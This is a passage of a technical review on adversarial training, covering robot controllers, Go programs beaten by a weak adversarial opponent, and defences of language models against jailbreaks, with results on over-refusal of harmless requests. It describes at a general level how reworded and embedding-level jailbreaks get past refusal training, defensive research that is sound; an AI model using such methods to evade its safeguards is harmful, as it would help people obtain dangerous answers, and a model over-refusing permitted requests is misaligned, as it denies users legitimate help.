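No existing method comes close to resisting every known attack. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, cite a benchmark of defences meant for multiple or unforeseen attacks. The best method's accuracy fell to only 3.3% under the attack it handled worst. Averages like Kaufmann's can hide such failures, even though an attacker needs to find only one.

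Dai and colleagues argue that developers should therefore plan for successful attacks and make defences easy to update. They define a resilient defence by four properties:

- it stays robust to attacks that it has already met;
- it has some robustness to a new attack when that attack first appears;
- it recovers quickly, reaching the same standard against the new attack as against old ones;
- it keeps high clean accuracy throughout.

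In the full version of the problem, the defender sees only the altered inputs that attackers submit and must use them to work out how to retrain. Dai and colleagues also propose an easier version, in which the defender learns exactly what changes the new attack allows and can generate more examples.

Updating a network as new attacks are discovered is a more realistic goal than building one that withstands everything, but it has the same difficulties as multi-attack training. Each update adds another threat model that the network must resist, and some threat models conflict. There may also be very few examples of a newly discovered attack, and Clarysse and colleagues found that training against an attack can backfire when examples are scarce.

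Resilience also allows the first attacks to succeed. That may be tolerable for ad blockers. Kang and colleagues point out that advertisers already alter pixels to defeat the previous generation of blockers. Resilience offers much less protection where a single early mistake could cause serious harm.

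## Robots, board games and language models

A general solution would also have to work outside image classification. Researchers have tried adversarial training on robot controllers, programs that play Go and language models. The robot and Go experiments are useful because the developers could state exactly what the system had to withstand, so a failure is hard to blame on an unforeseen attack. Nobody can yet specify the full set of attacks on language models.

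### A robot that follows its operator

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built a four-wheeled robot that responds to gestures. While switched on, it faces its operator and stays about a metre away. One network, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, recognises the gestures in camera images. A second network maps 541 distance readings from a laser scanner to one of seven movements.

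A robot acts on a stream of inputs, so it matters where its errors fall as well as how many there are. Lechner and colleagues distinguished three kinds:

- a transient error affects a single input, while the network handles all the inputs close to it correctly;
- a systematic error affects every input;
- a conditional error affects one region of inputs, while the network does well on average elsewhere.

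Researchers trained a robot's gesture-recognition network against the fast gradient sign method with perturbation budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, well below the 4/255 usual on ImageNet. They then counted how often the network misread a gesture and wrongly switched the robot on or off in seven test scenarios.

| Training budget | Accuracy on training images, under attack (%) | Clean validation accuracy (%) | Misread gestures |
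|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7 (no attack) | 98.4 | 2 |
| 1/255 | 52.0 | 92.8 | 2 |
| 2/255 | 32.5 | 71.9 | 18 |

The 18 errors occurred across all seven scenarios, which Lechner and colleagues took as a sign that the errors were transient. But the network trained at 2/255 had not become robust. About 45% of the images show the idle pose, so a network that always answered "idle" would have beaten its 32.5% accuracy under attack. Lechner and colleagues had only 1,825 training images and retrained only the last few layers. Adversarial training therefore failed outright in this experiment, which provides little evidence of how much ordinary performance would suffer if the training had worked.

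For the movement network they used a more general method, safety-domain training, which replaces the ball around each training example with any set of inputs that share a required response:

$$\min_\theta\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{x\in D_j}L\big(z_j,f_\theta(x)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, D_j is a set of laser scans, z_j is the response required for all of them, and λ is the weight on safety. The rule was that the robot must not move forward when something is less than 20 cm in front of it. At safety level 1, the rule applied when at least three neighbouring beams measured less than 20 cm. At level 2, a single beam was enough, and level 3 also covered scans in which the other beams reached up to 4 metres instead of 3. Training used an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the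 networks had a guarantee that PGD cannot provide.

The standard network completed all seven driving scenarios, which included a narrow hallway and a route around boxes, but an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The networks with guarantees were immune to this attack, but they completed only five scenarios at level 1, four at level 2 and none at level 3. The failures at levels 1 and 2 were conditional errors, which occurred only while the robot was moving forward, close to the situations that the rule covers.

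Lechner and colleagues also proved, under some assumptions, that a network trained this way has an average loss inside the safety domains no higher than outside them. This compares two regions for the same network, so it doesn't show that the training made the network perform worse outside the domains. The driving tests are better evidence that it did.

The safety rule was exact and sensible, so the method is at fault. A few lines of ordinary code could block forward movement whenever a beam reads less than 20 cm, without retraining the network. Some of the harm may come from the upper bound, which can overestimate the worst case and so penalise a network that is already safe.

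#### Larger models and newer training methods

A year later, in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models to see whether newer techniques had removed the problem. They retrained every layer of the gesture network, tried larger networks and vision transformers, and added adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. They measured clean accuracy on 459 new images collected to resemble real use, and robust accuracy on the validation images with a budget of 8/255.

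| Network | Training | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy, new images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, 4/255 | 77.0 | 68.6 |
| ViT-Small | Standard | 0.8 | 94.1 |
| ViT-Large | Standard | 20.8 | 85.9 |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial, 8/255 | 58.0 | 47.2 |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial, 8/255, with weight perturbation | 89.7 | 88.9 |

With weight perturbation, ViT-Large became much more robust and lost no clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 5.2 points lower than that of ViT-Small, the best standard network, but it was 88.9 points more accurate under attack. Lechner and colleagues concluded that the harm to accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude, which is clearly wrong for this network. The 5.2-point gap could still matter, because their earlier work suggested that the robot needs a gesture network with more than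 90% validation accuracy. The robust accuracy is also an upper bound, since the attack was fairly simple, and it was measured on about 200 images.

The other two tasks support their pessimism better. In one, networks trained on summer and winter drives steered a simulated car using camera images. Most of the standard networks completed all 200 summer and winter test runs without leaving the road, while no network adversarially trained with a large perturbation budget could drive safely. Adversarial training also caused many more crashes in autumn and night scenes, a natural shift because the training data included neither. The networks with the best record over all four conditions had standard training.

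In the laser-scanner task, increasing the network from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters improved accuracy by only a few points. No network with a safety guarantee reached the 80% validation accuracy that the physical robot seems to need.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go is a favourable case for adversarial training. The attacker can make only legal moves, and the rules determine who wins. The best programs are also far stronger than any human, whereas image classifiers struggle to beat people at ordinary recognition. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, add that playing well and resisting attack do not fundamentally conflict, since the opponent is always trying to win.

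Even superhuman Go programs are vulnerable to adversarial opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program.

 

The opponent is a weak player that loses to amateurs. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe. One author learned to use this attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

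Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun using the first, which starts a small share of the program's practice games from hand-written positions that show the ring attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture.

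They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The attackers could query the program's network but not see its weights. In the table, "search" is the number of steps the defended program uses to look ahead before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 steps.

| Defence | Search | New attacker's win rate (%) | Attacker's training compute, as % of the defended program's |
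|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| Nine-round arms race | 4,096 | 59 | 26 |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

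Every defence failed against a new attacker. These attackers usually needed far less computation than the programs they beat, though the transformer was an exception because Tseng and colleagues trained it only briefly. The transformer also lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, so convolutional networks are not the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against an opponent that reasons as it does.

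Defending against a known attacker was much easier. When KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attackers to the training data, the attackers' win rates fell from 65% to 3% and from 91% to zero. In the arms race, the final program also beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. But attackers could beat the program again by slightly changing the ring's size or the group of stones inside it. A human amateur can defend against nearly all of these variants by capturing the inner group first.

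The defences did make attacks require more computation. The attacker that won 81% of games against the arms-race program at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster attack methods might allow training on a large enough variety of attacks.

The arms race also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With equal search, the final program lost 66% of its games to the version it started from. If Go has no fundamental conflict between strength and robustness, the training procedure must have caused the decline. The attack games may not be the only cause, since Tseng and colleagues also simplified other parts of KataGo's training.

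The threat model in Go includes every legal game, so these failures come from the method. The training covered too few of those games, and what the program learned from them did not generalise.

### Why a prompt has no small ball around it

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker looks for a prompt, often called a jailbreak, that gets a harmful answer anyway.

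Limiting how many words change in a prompt does not ensure that the right response stays the same, unlike limiting how much pixel values change in an image. Changing "wasps" to "neighbours" in a question about poison reverses the right response, while a rewording can change every word and leave the request the same. A developer wants to cover every prompt that makes the same harmful request, and no norm describes that set.

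The correct output is also harder to define, because a model can give a harmful answer in countless ways. *MixAT* (2025) uses a loss with three parts, which earlier work had introduced:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(\text{harmful answer}\mid\hat x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(\text{safe answer}\mid\hat x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here x̂ is an attacked version of a harmful request, and x and y are an ordinary prompt and its answer. Minimising the loss makes harmful answers less likely and safe ones more likely. The last term preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

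### Training on prompts and on activations

The most direct approach is to generate attack prompts and train the model to refuse them. Generating the prompts takes a lot of compute because a program has to search through combinations of tokens. One such method, R2D2, needs more than 100 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters.

PGD can't search through tokens directly. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) explains that turning text into tokens is not differentiable, so PGD has no gradient to follow back to the words. An attack can instead shift the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. Latent adversarial training does the same to activations, the numbers the model computes in its inner layers. The attack looks for a small shift that makes a harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to give a harmless answer despite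 the shift.

This again limits the shifts to a ball, but most shifted embeddings correspond to no text that anyone could type. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) chose the ball's size by trying several values, so the size is a training setting and doesn't describe what an attacker can do. To limit side effects, the method also trains on harmless data or penalises the model for drifting from its original answers.

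*MixAT* combines the two approaches by rewording a harmful request and then perturbing the embeddings of the reworded version. The table shows its results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The attack column gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded, so lower is better. XSTest consists of harmless requests that sound harmful, MT-Bench tests conversation, and MMLU tests knowledge. Higher is better on all three.

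| Adversarial training | Attack success (%) | XSTest (%) | MT-Bench (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 98.8 | 61.4 | 56.2 |
| Generated attack prompts (R2D2) | 77.5 | 33.6 | 50.2 | 56.1 |
| Reworded prompts | 77.5 | 94.0 | 54.1 | 56.4 |
| Embeddings | 70.0 | 50.8 | 55.5 | 54.8 |
| Activations, with drift penalty | 97.5 | 93.2 | 62.1 | 55.4 |
| Activations, with harmless data | 52.5 | 38.4 | 54.4 | 22.9 |
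| *MixAT* | 15.0 | 74.0 | 54.3 | 55.8 |

The combined method made the model far more robust and hardly changed its knowledge score, but the model did worse in conversation and its score on harmless requests fell by about 25 points. On Llama3-8B, the same method lowered MMLU only from 60.8% to 59.1% but lowered XSTest from 98.0% to 40.0%. A developer who checked only knowledge benchmarks would miss most of the decline.

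The attack success rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test requests, so small differences mean little. The comparison may also be unfair to activation training. On Llama3-8B, at least one attack succeeded for 40.0% of requests against the version published by the method's developers, compared with 67.5% against the version retrained for *MixAT*.

### Attacks on deployed models

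Companies now use adversarial training when preparing their models for release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it effective at making models resist misuse but says that attackers still consistently find new attacks that work. Like KataGo's developer, these companies need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so each round of training covers attacks that people have already found.

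In an interim update of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The figure came from the models' developers, and the success rate had been falling. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) calls adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense". It cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 deployed systems, but also finds that developers' efforts have greatly increased the work an attacker must do.

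None of these figures measures the effect of adversarial training alone, because deployed systems also use filters and other safeguards, and a successful attack must get past all of them.

### Refusing harmless requests

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-refusal as a model turning down a request that sounds harmful but is benign. This is the nearest equivalent of lost clean accuracy. The measured rate of over-refusal depends heavily on the test. In *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), the standard Llama3-8B chat model refused 5% of the harmless requests in XSTest and 67% of those in OR-Bench, a harder collection.

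Refusing more does not by itself make a model safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 language models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests, and the one that refused the most harmless requests still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. With only 21 models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. The models also differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the result doesn't contradict *MixAT*, where adversarial training of a single model reduced both successful attacks and helpful answers.

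At least some over-refusal is avoidable. *Please refuse to answer me!* changed how Llama3 chooses its words, without retraining it, and cut the average over-refusal rate from 32.6% to 16.6%. The model still refused 99.1% of malicious requests, compared with 99.3% before. But those were mostly plain requests, so the result does not show that the model would refuse malicious requests as reliably under attack.

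Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, traced over-refusal to the models' internal representations, which do not clearly separate malicious requests from harmless ones that resemble them. If the two are close together, a ball around a malicious request may contain harmless ones, and training the model to refuse everything in the ball would teach it to refuse those too. Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of error in digit classifiers that kept the same prediction when a change to the image changed the correct label. On this account, over-refusal comes from a poor threat model, so a better attack algorithm would not fix it.

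Many of the successful attacks work because training did not cover them. In *MixAT*'s tests, training on reworded prompts cut the success rate of that kind of attack on Zephyr-7B from 87.5% to 2.5%, but another kind still succeeded 57.5% of the time. Similarly, ℓ∞ training can leave an image classifier open to ℓ2 attacks. A complete description of harmful prompts would help but might not be enough. Go has a complete description of its legal moves, and Go programs still lose to small variations on attacks they have trained against.

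## Changing adversarial training to keep natural performance

Most of the results so far come from one basic recipe for adversarial training. Researchers have since changed nearly every part of that recipe, usually to recover some lost clean accuracy. Their results are hard to compare because some groups tested their models under natural shifts and others tested them under attacks. Two of the largest reported gains in robustness also disappear under stronger attacks.

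### Treating clean and attacked images differently

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract each internal feature's average over the current batch of images and divide by its standard deviation, so that later layers receive values on a consistent scale. Attacked images shift these averages. Suppose a feature averages 1 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the layer subtracts 2, which leaves averages of −1 for the clean images and +1 for the attacked ones, whereas normalising each group separately would centre both on 0.

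Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, gave the network two sets of normalisation layers. Their method, AdvProp, handles each batch in three steps:

1. Attack the clean images, using the second set of normalisation layers.
2. Compute the loss on the clean images with the first set and on the attacked images with the second.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights, nearly all of which the two groups share.

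At test time the network uses only the first set. With EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, AdvProp raised accuracy by 0.7 points on ImageNet, 7.0 on ImageNet-A and 4.8 on Stylized-ImageNet. It also lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C by 6.5 points. Adversarial training had reduced performance on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C for nearly every architecture in ARES-Bench, but AdvProp's gains show that training on adversarial examples does not have to cause those losses.

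The separate statistics may not explain all of AdvProp's gains. AdvProp also trains on every clean image, whereas Mądry and colleagues' method trains only on attacked ones. Kireev and colleagues improved accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images just by using a small perturbation budget.

Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022) changed the attack instead, in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*. Their attack adds up perturbations at several scales:

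$$x'=x+\sum_{s} m_s\,\delta_s$$

At the finest scale, the perturbation δ changes each pixel separately. At coarser scales, it changes all the pixels in a block by the same amount, and the multiplier m allows larger changes. A large, smooth change in brightness can leave an object easy to recognise, but the usual ℓ∞ budget rules it out. Pyramid training raised ViT-B's clean accuracy on ImageNet by 1.82 points and improved seven measures of natural robustness by 1.76 to 15.68 points.

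Neither group presented its method as a defence, and the main results of both are for unattacked images, so they don't show how much robust accuracy the networks kept. There is little reason to expect much from AdvProp, because its objective never requires the network to classify attacked images correctly with the normalisation layers it uses at test time. Both methods show that adversarial examples can work as data augmentation, but these results don't show that one network can achieve both natural and adversarial robustness.

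### Changing the objective

Five other methods are designed to keep adversarial robustness while losing less clean accuracy. All five were tested on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so their results can be roughly compared.

#### Different goals for attacker and defender

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre et al., 2023) argues that PGD, the usual attack, should not maximise the loss, because a high loss does not guarantee a wrong answer.

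An attack that maximises the loss can miss a change to an image that causes an error. Suppose a network chooses among ten classes, and one change leaves 11% probability on the right class, 9% on one wrong class and 10% on each of the others. The network still classifies the image correctly, though the loss is −ln 0.11, or about 2.2. A second change leaves 49% on the right class and 51% on a wrong one, so the network misclassifies the image. The loss is only about 0.7, so the attack uses the first change instead.

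Robey and colleagues instead maximise the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\neq y}\;\big[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

The attack runs once for each wrong class j and keeps the change with the largest margin. If the search were exact, a positive margin would mean the change produces an adversarial example, and a negative margin would prove that none exists. The defender still minimises the ordinary loss on the attacked image, which limits the error because the loss is an upper bound on it. The attacker and defender now have different objectives, so the game is non-zero-sum.

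With ten attack steps, the new method reached 85.4% clean accuracy and 44.3% under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack. Ordinary adversarial training reached 83.7% and 44.4%, so the new method gained 1.7 points of clean accuracy and lost only 0.1 points under attack. Changing the number of attack steps still traded one accuracy for the other, with 87.0% and 41.4% at five steps and 82.1% and 45.3% at twenty.

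The method also prevents most robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls as training continues. The ordinary network lost 6.8 points of robust accuracy under ten-step PGD between its best and final checkpoints, while the new one lost 0.3. But the ordinary network lost only 1.7 points under APGD, and developers can avoid much of the decline by stopping training early. The new attack also needs a separate search for every wrong class, or nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

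#### Weaker attacks near the boundary

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified CIFAR-10 training images so close to the decision boundary that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could change the network's prediction. Weakening the attack on these images during training barely affected final robustness, and a moderate attack on them gave better clean accuracy than a full one. Weakening the attack on all the other images made the network much less robust.

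Their method therefore uses a small, fixed budget for the boundary images. It also adds a second term to the loss. The program makes two augmented versions of an image, x₁ and x₂, attacks each one and blends the results. The network's output on the blend should match the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked versions:

$$f\big(\lambda x_1'+(1-\lambda)x_2'\big)\approx\lambda f(x_1)+(1-\lambda)f(x_2)$$

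Wang and colleagues want the network's internal response to change gradually as the image changes, as long as the final label stays the same. Ordinary adversarial training gives every altered version of an image the same hard label, which they think makes the decision boundary needlessly complicated.

Robust Alignment makes small but consistent gains over ordinary adversarial training. It raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% on CIFAR-10, from 56.6% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 46.3% to 46.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 to 1.2 points. An older method that also rewards consistency between augmented images had already reached 83.4% clean and 47.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Robust Alignment beats it by less than 0.3 points on each measure, which is about the size of the variation between training runs.

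#### Random changes instead of the worst one

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) redefines success as probabilistic robustness, the chance that a classifier labels an image correctly after a random perturbation, here drawn from Gaussian noise around the image. A network can do well on this measure and still fail under the worst perturbation, as Ford and colleagues' work on noise implies.

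The training attack takes noisy gradient steps, so that it samples from many harmful changes instead of always climbing to the most harmful one. The loss then gives less weight to the hardest examples:

$$\sum_i w_i\,L(\theta,x_i',y_i),\qquad w_i\propto e^{-\beta L(\theta,x_i',y_i)}$$

At the highest noise level, the method raised probabilistic robustness on CIFAR-10 from 77.0% to 80.6% and clean accuracy from 82.0% to 82.4%. Accuracy fell from 45.8% to 32.5% under PGD, and from 44.9% to 30.5% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also follows gradients. Each drop is more than a quarter of the network's robust accuracy, though Zhang and colleagues call this a "nominal decrease". On CIFAR-100, the same network gained 12.9 points of probabilistic robustness but lost 5.0 points of accuracy under PGD and 1.0 point of clean accuracy.

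At low noise levels, the probabilistic scores are higher than clean accuracy (95.5% against 82.4%), so they evidently exclude images the network misclassified without noise. The scores are more like a test on noisy images than a test of security.

It is also unclear how much the weights contribute. Zhang and colleagues give 0.001 as an example value for β, at which an image with a loss of 5 would count 99.5% as much as one with a loss of zero. On a larger network and CIFAR-100, removing the weights lowered probabilistic robustness from 67.1% to 64.0%. If β was 0.001 in that experiment, the differences in weight could hardly have caused a three-point change, and variation between training runs is a more likely cause.

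#### Gradients that pull in different directions

Several methods train on a fixed mixture of the loss on clean examples and the loss on attacked examples. Each loss has a gradient that gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. If the two gradients' contributions are equal and opposite, they cancel and the network learns nothing from that step. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the gradients differ more in direction as the attack budget grows.

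The method computes the clean and adversarial gradients and the cosine of the angle between them, then chooses an update that favours clean accuracy. If the cosine is below a threshold, such as 0.8, it adds enough of the clean gradient to bring the combined update within about 37 degrees of the clean one. Otherwise, it uses the clean gradient alone.

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.4% with an equal mixture of the two losses to 86.6%, and accuracy under PGD rose from 47.0% to 74.4%. AutoAttack, however, reduced the same network's accuracy to 35.2%, below the 46.7% that ordinary adversarial training reached on the same architecture in Wang and colleagues' tests. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased clean accuracy to 90.1% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 24.7%.

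Other results suggest that PGD was missing errors. Quadrupling the attack budget to 32/255 lowered accuracy under PGD by only about four points. Xue and colleagues tried to rule out hidden gradients with Square, which does not use gradients. But a standard-trained ResNet-18 with no defence kept 70.3% accuracy under their version of Square, so the attack was far too weak to rule out hidden gradients.

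#### Extra classes for attacked images

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, questioned whether an attacked image should keep its original label. They compared four kinds of adversarial training and found that more than 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, once attacked, fooled either all four networks or none. They concluded that some attacked images are too hard to learn under their original labels.

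One method doubles the number of classes by adding a dummy class for each original one. The label for a clean picture of a frog is mostly "frog" and partly "dummy frog", while the label for an attacked one is mostly "dummy frog" and partly "frog". At test time, the program counts either answer as "frog". Added to ordinary adversarial training, the method raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 88.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 58.6%.

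In an early experiment, the labels separated clean and attacked images completely, and the network did very well under PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues took this as a reason to use mixed labels, but it was also a warning that the extra classes could make a network look robust to attacks resembling those in training. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) later re-evaluated the defence in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* and lowered its measured robust accuracy from 58.6% to 29.5%.

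The gain in clean accuracy is unaffected, since measuring it doesn't involve an attack. The network therefore shows the familiar trade-off, because it is more accurate than an ordinary adversarially trained network but much less robust.

#### The five objectives compared

Each baseline in this table is the ordinary adversarial training that the same group used for comparison. The robust figures come from the strongest attack reported for the modified network.

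| Change to the objective | Baseline clean (%) | Baseline robust (%) | Modified clean (%) | Modified robust (%) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero-sum, ten steps | 83.7 | 44.4 | 85.4 | 44.3 | APGD |
| Robust Alignment | 82.9 | 46.7 | 83.7 | 47.9 | AutoAttack |
| Probabilistic | 82.0 | 44.9 | 82.4 | 30.5 | Carlini–Wagner |
| Conflict-aware | 82.4 | – | 86.6 | 35.2 | AutoAttack |
| Dummy classes | 82.9 | 46.7 | 88.8 | 29.5 | Attack by Yu and colleagues (AutoAttack for the baseline) |

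The two methods that gained the most clean accuracy have low robust accuracy, and the two that kept their robustness gained less than two points. The better of the latter two is still roughly eight points below Zhang and colleagues' standard-trained ResNet-18, which reached 93.8% on clean images. The main results for all five methods also omit natural shifts. If accuracy on shifted images follows clean accuracy, as it does on ImageNet-V2, the two methods that kept their robustness would probably gain only a point or two there as well.

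### Training on natural changes

The methods above all keep a threat model made of small pixel changes, or something close to it. A more direct way to prepare a network for snow is to put snow in the threat model. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, calls this model-based robust training. It keeps the worst-case objective but replaces the addition of δ with a learned function G:

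$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(\theta,\,G(x,\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

G is a network that redraws an image under different conditions, and δ is now a short list of settings, such as how much snow to add. Developers first train G on pictures from both conditions, such as clear and snowy streets, but the pictures don't have to show the same street in both. Then, while training the classifier, they search for the settings that give each image the highest loss, or try several at random and keep the worst.

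The threat model then includes changes far larger than a pixel budget allows, and the correct label stays the same as long as G alters only the weather. But developers need to know which shift to expect and have pictures of it. Training against snow doesn't guarantee robustness to an unfamiliar viewpoint, and the objective doesn't protect against small pixel changes. Robey's experiments include out-of-distribution tests on traffic signs. They also use a model learned from one dataset to train classifiers on another, which would reduce the need for new pictures.

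#### Elastic, occlusion and wave distortions

In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) compared adversarial training with training on six simple distortions that don't require a learned model: elastic warping, a large dot covering part of the image, wave-shaped distortion, Gaussian noise, blur and changes in colour saturation. They used a ResNet-152 pre-trained on ImageNet and five datasets, including birds, cars and CIFAR-10.

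They first set the strength of each perturbation, including the attack, so that it lowered a standard network's accuracy by about ten points. Without this step, a method might look better only because its test was easier. They then trained networks on clean images and one kind of altered image.

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on every dataset except CIFAR-10. Training on elastic, occlusion or wave distortions did not lower it on any dataset, and on CIFAR-10 training on any of the six natural distortions raised it. Training on noise lowered clean accuracy on three datasets and blur on one, though by less than adversarial training did. Gulshad and colleagues also found that training on elastic, occlusion and wave distortions made networks more accurate under attack, while adversarial training made them less accurate on naturally distorted images.

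Matching the strengths limits what the attack results can show. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, PGD reduces a standard network's accuracy to about zero. An attack that lowers accuracy by only ten points must be much weaker, so resisting it is closer to tolerating a little noise than to withstanding a determined attacker. Gulshad and colleagues used a ten-step attack similar to PGD and did not have AutoAttack, which appeared the same year. Their result still shows that some augmentations help against weak attacks without lowering clean accuracy, but not that these augmentations can replace adversarial training.

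#### Adversarial training on bird sounds

Ordinary adversarial training can also help under a real distribution shift. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bioacoustics*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) studied bird recordings. The training and test recordings were made in different environments with different methods, so the shift was part of the task, not an artificial corruption.

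Researchers trained two sound classifiers, a ConvNeXt and a network that compares each sound with learned examples. They used two kinds of attack in training. One maximised the classification loss, as PGD does, and the other pushed the network's internal representation of a sound as far as possible from the original. Adversarial training, particularly with the first kind, improved performance on unattacked test recordings by an average of 10.5% in relative terms, so a score of 40 would rise to about 44. It also made the networks more robust to both kinds of attack.

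This is the clearest case here of adversarial training improving both performance under natural shifts and robustness to attacks. Background noise may partly explain this, since adversarial training also made image classifiers more accurate on noisy pictures. Heinrich and colleagues tested only bird sounds, and they evaluated robustness with the same kinds of attack they used in training. The study disproves the general claim that adversarial training must hurt performance under natural shifts, but it provides less evidence of how the networks would withstand a new kind of attack.

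### Mixing two classifiers

A developer can also leave training alone and combine two finished networks. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) average the probabilities from a standard classifier g and an adversarially trained classifier h:

$$p(x)=(1-\alpha)\,g(x)+\alpha\,h(x)$$

Suppose the robust classifier has a weight α of 0.6 in the mixture. If it gives the right class a probability more than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, higher than any other class, the standard classifier cannot change the answer. For an attacked picture of a frog, the robust classifier might give 85% to "frog" and 10% to "cat", while the standard one gives 100% to "cat". The mixture is still right, with 51% for "frog" and 46% for "cat".

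On a clean picture of a frog, the robust classifier might make a low-confidence mistake, giving 45% to "cat" and 35% to "frog". If the standard classifier gives 95% to "frog" and 3% to "cat", the mixture gives 59% to "frog" and 28% to "cat", which corrects the mistake.

The method works only if the robust classifier is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues found that robust classifiers often have this property, even under attack. MixedNUTS strengthens it, without further training of either network, by passing the robust classifier's scores through a nonlinear function with three adjustable parameters. On CIFAR-100, the mixture was 7.86 points more accurate on clean images than the robust classifier alone, and only 0.87 points less accurate under attacks adapted to the mixture.

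That is a better trade-off than any of the five modified objectives achieved on CIFAR-10, although running two networks takes more computation for every prediction. The combination's performance under natural shifts is harder to predict. The standard classifier might restore some accuracy on unusual viewpoints, where adversarially trained networks do badly. But a shift such as fog may also lower the robust classifier's confidence, and an attacker could then fool the standard classifier and have it outvote the robust one.

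### Tests of all three properties

The next table shows whether each method's main results cover clean accuracy, natural shifts and attacks. A dash means the results do not include that test.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Natural shifts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvProp | Yes | Yes | – |
| Pyramid adversarial training | Yes | Yes | – |
| Non-zero-sum training | Yes | – | APGD |
| Robust Alignment | Yes | – | AutoAttack |
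| Probabilistic training | Yes | Random noise only | PGD and Carlini–Wagner |
| Conflict-aware training | Yes | – | AutoAttack |
| Dummy classes | Yes | – | AutoAttack, then a stronger attack |
| Model-based training | – | Yes | – |
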